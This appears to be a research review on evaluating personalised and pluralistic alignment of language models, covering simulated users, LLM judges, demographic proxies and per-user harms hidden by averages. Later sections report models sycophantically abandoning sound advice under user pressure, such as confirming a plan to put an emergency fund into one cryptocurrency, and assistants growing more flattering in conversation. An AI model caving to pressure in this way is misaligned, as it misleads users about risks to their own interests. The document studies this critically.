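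### GPT-4o in the participants' place

Kirk and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. Its prompt contained the person's demographic details, description of their values and wishes for how an AI should behave. In one version, GPT-4o read the participant's four real conversations and ranked the models. In the other, it received only the topic and held its own conversations with all four models before ranking them.

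Both versions came close to the participants' overall preferences. The researchers estimated each model's popularity from the human rankings and again from the simulated ones. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.99 for the version that read transcripts and 0.98 for the one that held conversations, though each correlation is based on only four models. The version that held conversations put the models in the same order as the participants did. The one that read transcripts placed the pooled model ahead of the personalised one, reversing the comparison that matters most for personalisation. The mistake is understandable because the gap in the human rankings was so narrow, but it means that the simulation could not have settled which of the two people preferred.

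Individual rankings were much less accurate. The researchers measured accuracy with Kendall's tau, which is the share of the six model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 on average for random ones and −1 for reversed ones. To estimate a ceiling, they compared each participant's ranking with the order implied by their own ratings.

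| Ranking compared with the participant's own | Average tau | Pairs in the same order | Favourite correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| GPT-4o after its own conversations | 0.11 | 56% | 32% |
| The same overall order for everyone | 0.18 | 59% | 31% |
| GPT-4o after reading the real conversations | 0.22 | 61% | 40% |
| The participant's own ratings | 0.57 | 79% | 69% |

The middle row is derived from the participants' estimated win rates. It describes a rule that ranks the models in the same order for everyone, with the personalised model first, then the pooled, base and prompted ones. By tau, GPT-4o did worse than this rule when it held its own conversations, even though it had a profile of every participant. It did better when it read the real conversations, especially at naming the favourite, but some of that advantage may come from recognising which conversation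 anyone would think had gone well.

GPT-4o's rankings were inaccurate partly because it favoured whichever model came first. After its own conversations, it ranked the first model best 45% of the time and the last only 7% of the time. Participants ranked the model in each position best close to the expected 25% of the time. The researchers had shuffled the positions, so the bias affected every model about equally. It distorted many individual rankings but largely cancelled out in the overall order.

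Other differences may not cancel out. When simulated users chose the topic, they tended to pick stock debates such as universal basic income and remote work, while real people also raised abortion, Israel and Palestine, British immigration and recent news. A third version, in which GPT-4o started from the participant's real opening message, was no more accurate, so the choice of topic can't be the whole explanation.

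In conversation, the simulated users also wrote polished, wordy messages, repeated details from their profiles and flattered the assistant far more than people did. When a real user became more flattering, the assistant's next reply tended to become more sycophantic, whereas it tended to become less sycophantic when a simulated user did the same. A developer who tested only with simulated users could therefore miss flattery that builds up between an assistant and a person.

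The researchers used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with a simple prompt of the kind common in published work. Their results apply to that practice, not to the best that a simulator could achieve.

### Why agreement among simulators is weak evidence

One might hope to catch a simulator's mistakes by running several and checking where they disagree. Zerhoudi (2026), in *Wrong Together*, tested this on opinion surveys. Six language models answered 60 questions as residents of 12 countries would, and the study compared their answers with real survey results. Each model's estimate is the sum of three parts:

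estimate = true value + error common to all the models + that model's own error

Disagreement between models reflects only the errors they don't share. Suppose 40% of people in a country agree with a statement, and three models estimate 58%, 60% and 62%. The estimates are all within two points of their average, but that average is 20 points too high. Adding more models with the same shared error would make the average look more trustworthy without bringing it closer to the truth.

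In the study, the shared part made up 58% of the variance in the errors. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern for relevance. Their five models agreed with one another more than the annotators did, but still differed from the annotators. If several LLM judges all prefer a personalised answer, the reason may be a shared bias towards answers that mention the user.

Comparisons can be more accurate than single estimates. If 30% of people in a second country agree and the models estimate 50%, they are again 20 points too high, but their estimate of the difference between the two countries, 10 points, is correct. About two-thirds of the shared error was constant across countries and cancelled in this way. Disagreement was also a better sign of error for differences between countries, where a wrong estimate had more disagreement than an acceptable one 87% of the time, compared with 71% for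 single countries.

Accuracy improved only modestly, though. The average error was 19.9 percentage points for single countries and 16.6 for differences. Among differences that the data could clearly classify, 64% were wrong by more than 10 points. Sending the most disputed fifth to human respondents would have lowered that figure to 55% among the rest.

### The case for simulation

One argument for simulated users is that they cost less than real ones. The 530 PRISM-X participants earned £12 an hour for an average of 52 minutes, or about £5,500 in total, before the costs of recruitment and analysis. That is affordable for one study, but a team that changes its model every week cannot do this each time. The participants had returned after two years, so bringing users back is not always as infeasible as Salemi, Killingback and Zamani suggest.

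Simulations are also easier to repeat. The same simulated users can be used to test every new version of a system, with no fatigue or memory of the last one, provided that the developer of the underlying model doesn't change it in the meantime. Despite their criticism, Balepur and colleagues used simulated users to check basic qualities such as citation accuracy, and they regard such tests as necessary but insufficient.

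A simulator can also rank systems correctly if it often gets individuals wrong. Suppose 60% of users prefer system 1 to system 2, and the simulator matches each user's choice only 60% of the time, whichever system they prefer. System 1 then wins 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the simulated comparisons. That is much smaller than the real 60%, but 10,000 simulated users would be enough to make clear which system was ahead.

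PRISM-X supports this argument when the differences between models are large. GPT-4o ranked the two trained models above the base model, and the base model above the prompted one, as people did, both when it read transcripts and when it held its own conversations. Better simulators may detect smaller differences. *SimulatorArena* (2025) provides a way to check simulators by comparing their ratings of assistants with those of people who used the assistants for maths tutoring or writing documents. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) used SimulatorArena's 909 human conversations and found that specially trained simulators tracked people's ratings more closely than prompted ones did, at every model size.

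Simulators can also imitate what people write. In *HumanLM* (2026), 111 people wrote replies to Reddit posts and compared them with simulated replies, and 68.6% called those from the HumanLM simulator "most similar" or "nearly identical" to their own. However, a simulator that writes like someone may still fail to predict which assistant they would prefer. Evidence on personalised requests is especially thin. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), a study of how people informally try out models, found that human checks mostly supported LLM judges on ordinary prompts but were too small and inconsistent to validate them on personalised ones.

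The ranking argument fails if the simulator's errors favour one system. In the example above, suppose the simulator matches 70% of the people who prefer system 2 but only 50% of those who prefer system 1. Its overall accuracy is 58%, only slightly lower than before, but system 1 now wins just 42% of the comparisons, so the ranking is reversed. This is a particular risk in tests of personalised against generic answers, because only the personalised answers can mention facts from the user's history, and some judges reward that.

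A few human judgements can help correct such a bias. Zerhoudi estimated the models' shared error on each question from real answers in seven countries and subtracted it from the estimates for the other five. This reduced the average error in those five countries from 19.4 to 12.9 points. Chatbot evaluators could similarly have a small group of users rate each assistant, measure how far the simulator overrates it, and adjust the simulated scores for everyone else. That would work only if the simulator overrates an assistant by about the same amount for different users.

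## What a personalisation score says about pluralistic alignment

If such corrections made an indirect measure always agree with what users would have said, a pooled model that scored well on it would be good at fitting its answers to the people in the test. But pluralistic alignment also covers people who reveal nothing about themselves and people the test left out. A good average score can also hide users whom personalisation has made worse off.

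### One score and three forms of pluralism

A personalisation score is mainly evidence of steerability. In one successful case, Xu and colleagues adjusted a model to people's survey answers. The model then placed each person on a scale from secular to religiously traditional views, and its placements correlated at 0.73 with people's real positions. Without the adjustment, the model placed everyone at the same point because it had no information about them.

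A model can steer well even if that shared starting point is unfair. Suppose a model answers "is it wrong to eat meat?" to each user's satisfaction when a profile describes the user's views, but presents only the arguments from taste and tradition when there is no profile. The model isn't Overton-pluralistic, but its steering score is perfect because every test case included a profile. To detect the problem, researchers would have to ask the question without a profile and check which reasonable positions the answer left out.

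Steering can work against distributional pluralism. Suppose 30% of adults think eating meat is wrong, and nothing in people's profiles indicates who they are. The best answer for every user is "not wrong", which is right 70% of the time, but a model that always gives it never reflects the view of the other 30%. A model that answered "wrong" 30% of the time would match the population, but it would match the individual user only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time.

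Instruction-tuned models tend to concentrate on one answer. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) had 23 open models rate texts for politeness, intimacy or offensiveness on a five-point scale. They measured how widely each model spread its probability, from 0 for a single rating to 1 for an even spread over all five. Base models averaged 0.92 and instruction-tuned models 0.27, which fits the overconfidence that Sorensen and colleagues reported in *Spectrum Tuning*. The instruction-tuned models' ratings were still closer to people's overall than the base models' were, so a wide spread does not prove that a model is pluralistic.

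### What an average hides

Suppose personalisation raises satisfaction by 1 point for 90% of users and lowers it by 4 points for the other 10%. The mean change is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5 points, the same as if every user had gained half a point.

| | 90% gain 1 point, 10% lose 4 | Everyone gains 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean change | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Change for the worst-off tenth | −4 | +0.5 |
| Share of users made worse off | 10% | 0% |

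The first system would make alignment less pluralistic if the 10% were people with unusual tastes. Researchers should therefore publish each person's results and report the mean alongside the results for the worst-off tenth and the share of people made worse off.

In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025), 307 smartphone users described their attitude to privacy and then decided whether apps should have access to data and features such as their contacts or camera. Adding a user's description to GPT-4o's prompt raised its agreement with that user's decisions by 4 percentage points on average, but the change for individuals ranged from a gain of 55 points to a loss of 33. The published statistics imply a standard deviation of about 12 points. If the changes followed a bell curve, agreement fell for more than a third of the participants, although some of the smaller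 falls would be due to chance.

Figures for the worst-off tenth can also mislead when each person supplies little data. The reward model in *One Adapts to Any* predicted PRISM participants' choices with 64.8% accuracy overall but only 37.9% for the worst-off tenth, which is worse than guessing. Luck alone could produce a figure this low. If the model's true accuracy were 65% for everybody and each person supplied ten test comparisons, the worst-off tenth would average about 37%. A fairer method would use part of each person's data to find the worst-off users and the rest to measure how well the model predicts their choices.

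Personalisation can reduce accuracy for people with majority views as well as those with minority views. On a survey of Americans' opinions, Xu and colleagues' adjustments improved accuracy overall but lowered it by 3.7 points on questions where the person held the majority view. Their model sometimes moved away from a correct conventional answer.

### Demographic groups as stand-ins for individuals

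Results by age, gender or country can replace results by person only if people in the same group want similar things. Group results are easier to produce, because results by person require several judgements from each person.

*Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) used ten datasets in which people had judged texts, for example for toxicity or irony, and measured how much of the variation in their judgements could be explained by facts about each person. Demographic facts, with attitudes and habits in some datasets, explained between 0.5% and 10.6%. In a survey about the 2012 US presidential election, similar information explained 72% of the variation in people's votes. Group membership and attitudes may therefore predict party politics well but most other judgements poorly.

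*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar result for offensiveness. No single demographic characteristic explained more than 6.2% of people's disagreement about the same text. Two people agreed 63–71% of the time, depending on the dataset, and at most about 3 percentage points more often when they belonged to the same group. Telling language models a rater's demographics hardly improved their predictions of that rater's judgements, but it raised the correlation between the models' average rating of a text and the raters' average from 0.43 to as much as 0.54.

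Both results can hold because averaging ratings reduces the effect of personal quirks but preserves any difference that the whole group shares. If the quirks have variance σ², they contribute only σ²/n to the variance of an average over n people. Demographic information can therefore help a model represent a population, which is useful for distributional pluralism, and still be nearly useless for fitting an answer to one member of it.

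Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, tested demographic proxies on the PRISM ratings themselves. People use PRISM's 100-point scale differently, and one person's 60 may be another's 80. PEBS therefore predicts person j's rating as

rating = a_j × (reward model's score) + b_j

where b_j measures how generous the person is and a_j how strongly their ratings follow the model's score. Estimates from a few ratings are unreliable, so PEBS moves each one towards the average for all raters. The person's own estimate gets the weight

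ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

where τ² is the real variation between people and V is the uncertainty in this person's estimate. If the two are equal, the result lies halfway between the personal estimate and the average.

This reduced the error in predicted ratings by 8.6% across 1,394 people. Raj then checked whether age, gender, region, education, political orientation or fluency in English explained the differences between raters. After correction for the number of tests, only a link between gender and generosity remained, and it explained 1.8% of the variation. Demographic groups therefore could not replace individual estimates. But the test concerned how people use the scale, and PEBS almost never changes which of two answers a person is predicted to prefer, so the result is weaker evidence about differences in taste.

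PEBS is another example of the problem with averages, since it helped 71.9% of raters and hurt 28.1%. It predicted worse than the pooled formula when it had about three ratings per person, and better only from about five. PEBS also moves its estimates furthest towards the average for people who give few ratings, so if minorities rate less, it treats them as more typical than they are.

Looking at characteristics one at a time may understate how much demographics can explain. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) reports that combinations of characteristics contributed substantially to explaining differences between raters. Hu and Collier's method could have missed this because it added up the effects of separate characteristics and ignored the possibility that, say, age matters more for women than for men. But a combination helps only if a model has learned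 how it relates to people's ratings. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) found that listing more characteristics in a prompt can make a model agree with people less. It also warns against the ecological fallacy, the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member.

### Who goes unmeasured

A test of how well answers fit a user's profile has nothing to score if the user has expressed no preference. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, note that people care about only a few of the many ways an answer could vary, and rarely say which at the start. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had a language model summarise the preferences of 5,000 ChatGPT users from their conversations. Between 10.6% and 16.1% of the users showed no clear preference on a given quality,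 such as tone or level of expertise. Some of them may not care, and others may never have mentioned what they prefer.

Asking users about their preferences can reach some of these people. Bose and colleagues' method chooses its questions by learning which preferences tend to go together, such as liking detailed explanations and liking worked examples. It matched 80.8% of users' preferences, compared with 68.5% for a method based on reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues obtained 94% of the benefit of a 131-question survey from about eight well-chosen questions. But predictions based on typical combinations of preferences are likely to be least accurate for people with unusual ones, and users who skip the questions still get the default.

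That default suits some people better than others. When Occhipinti and colleagues gave models no information about the rater, the models' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated people. Studies also tend to drop people who supply little data. *One Adapts to Any* excluded PRISM participants with fewer than six conversations, and Jin and colleagues trained only on users with enough history and meaningful feedback. Occhipinti and colleagues also had to leave out groups with too few raters, so their results cover three racial groups and nobody over 69.

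The tests do include other users, but as stereotypes. Occhipinti and colleagues told the same models to judge as a member of a particular group, then compared their ratings with those of real members. Averaged over all groups, this made almost no difference to how well instruction-tuned models matched people, but it improved the match for White people and men and worsened it for Black people, Asian people and women. The match worsened most for ratings of offensiveness. The table shows the ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

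| Rating and group | How far the group's real ratings differ from the average | How far naming the group moved instruction-tuned models' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, Black raters | +5.2 | +8.0 |
| Offensiveness, women | +0.3 | +3.9 |
| Politeness, Asian raters | −2.7 | +2.9 |

The models exaggerated a real difference for Black raters, produced one for women that did not exist and got the direction wrong for Asian raters. A simulated user built this way would reward a chatbot for answers that fit the stereotype. Base models improved for every group, so Occhipinti and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning caused the errors.

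Richer profiles can still produce caricature. When Xu and colleagues put people's general beliefs about the world in a prompt and asked for an opinion on a specific issue, 77.6% of the generated texts restated those beliefs, as in "everything happens for a reason, so...". Their own method, which used the same beliefs without putting them in the prompt, restated them in 0.9% of texts, close to the rate in texts people wrote themselves.

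### Pluralism in a conversation

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, object to judging pluralism from a collection of separate answers. Suppose 30% of users say that eating meat is wrong, 70% say it isn't, and a model agrees with each of them. Its answers together match the population's views exactly, but it has shown each user only their own view. Vishwarupe and colleagues would instead test whether disagreement stays visible during a conversation, especially when the user pushes back.

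In the paper's main example, a user plans to put an entire emergency fund into one cryptocurrency, and the model explains why this is risky. The user replies that the model is being too cautious and should just confirm the plan. The model does so, even though the user has applied pressure without offering a new argument. The "repair" in the paper's title means changing position for a reason rather than under pressure.

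Their Pluralistic Repair Score multiplies three numbers for the answer that follows the pressure:

score = S × G × R

S is 1 if the model presents its view as one among several, and 0 otherwise. G is 1 if the model openly says that the user's view conflicts with other views or evidence. R is 1 if the model justifies keeping its position or changes it for a new reason, ½ if the change is partly due to pressure, and 0 if the model simply gives in. A 0 on any of the three makes the whole score 0, as in the cryptocurrency example.

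The proposal rests mainly on philosophical argument, illustrated with a small dataset. The researchers wrote 198 two-message conversations for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used 100 of them with GPT-4o. Three outside annotators scored the results. Claude moved towards the user's view 73% of the time and GPT-4o 81%. Annotators judged only 18% of Claude's changes of position and 11% of GPT-4o's to be principled.

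These figures probably make the models look worse than ordinary use would. The user's second message never contained a new argument, so a model could change its answer on principle only if it thought of a new reason itself. Annotators also had instructions to count ambiguous changes as giving in. Claude's average score of 0.21 is hard to reconcile with the formula. An answer can score above zero only if it presents its view as one among several, and only 11.6% of Claude's second answers did so, which would limit the average over all 198 conversations to 0.116. The data suggest that both models often gave in under pressure, but the scores are unreliable.

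Vishwarupe and colleagues also accept that people disagree about what counts as a good reason. An annotator who wants published research and one who accepts personal experience could score the same conversation differently. They suggest reporting scores from several standpoints, or choosing annotators who reflect the people who will use the model. A model could score well while acknowledging only a narrow set of views, so the test would supplement, not replace, checks on the range of views.

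### Which differences a model should follow

A model that resists its user has to follow some standard other than the user's wishes. *Personalisation within bounds* (2023), by Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, proposes three tiers. Governments set limits that apply to everyone, companies add restrictions for their own products, and users adjust the model within those limits. The paper describes both the benefits and risks of personalisation, and the tiers are meant to preserve the benefits.

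One argument for limits set above the level of the user is that a model fitted closely to one person can entrench what that person already thinks. Xu and colleagues warn that their model might reinforce harmful views, and they would not personalise factual or safety-related content. Another argument is that some answers affect third parties. A landlord who wants help turning away tenants of a certain nationality would be more satisfied with a model that complied, but the tenants would be harmed.

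On the other side, whoever sets the limits also imposes values. Gârbacea answers the objection that detailed profiles make manipulation easier by arguing that giving everyone the same answers is itself "manipulation through homogenization". A company could also present the majority's taste as a safety rule, for instance by making a model evasive about sex because most customers prefer it. Users usually know their own circumstances better than a company does, and they bear most of the consequences when the subject is their own diet, money or religion.

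Gârbacea also wants accuracy and safety rules to be the same for everybody, so the two sides agree on more than this suggests. Some evidence suggests that models can adapt their manner without adapting the facts. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), personal information led models to offer more emotional validation in open-ended conversations, but did not systematically make them agree more with users' mistaken beliefs on exam-style questions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did find such an increase when they used messages written to invite agreement, so models may not keep manner and facts separate when users push them to agree.

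The harder cases lie between matters of fact and matters of style. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* gives the example of a narrower range of recommendations, which may be welcome in a highly personalised service but harmful to someone who needs to weigh a decision from several sides. Its annotators also did not find answers more useful in proportion to how much personalisation had changed them.

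A fit score can't show where the limits belong, because it takes the user's preference as the standard. In the study of phone permissions, some requests had no apparent benefit for the user or were unrelated to what the app was doing, and the researchers thought an assistant should refuse them. Participants refused only 55% of these requests. An assistant that fitted them perfectly would grant the other 45%, so it would get a perfect fit score but fail a security test. Which result to go by depends on whether one thinks people may share their own data as they like or that most of the participants had overlooked the risk.

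Participants' preferences also changed during the study. After seeing GPT-4o's reasons for decisions that differed from their own, they came to agree with 49% of those decisions. They accepted 60% of its refusals where they had first allowed access, but only 27% of its approvals where they had first refused. They may have noticed a risk they had missed, or a confident explanation may have swayed them. Researchers have to decide whether the first or the second decision counts as the user's preference before they can calculate a fit score.
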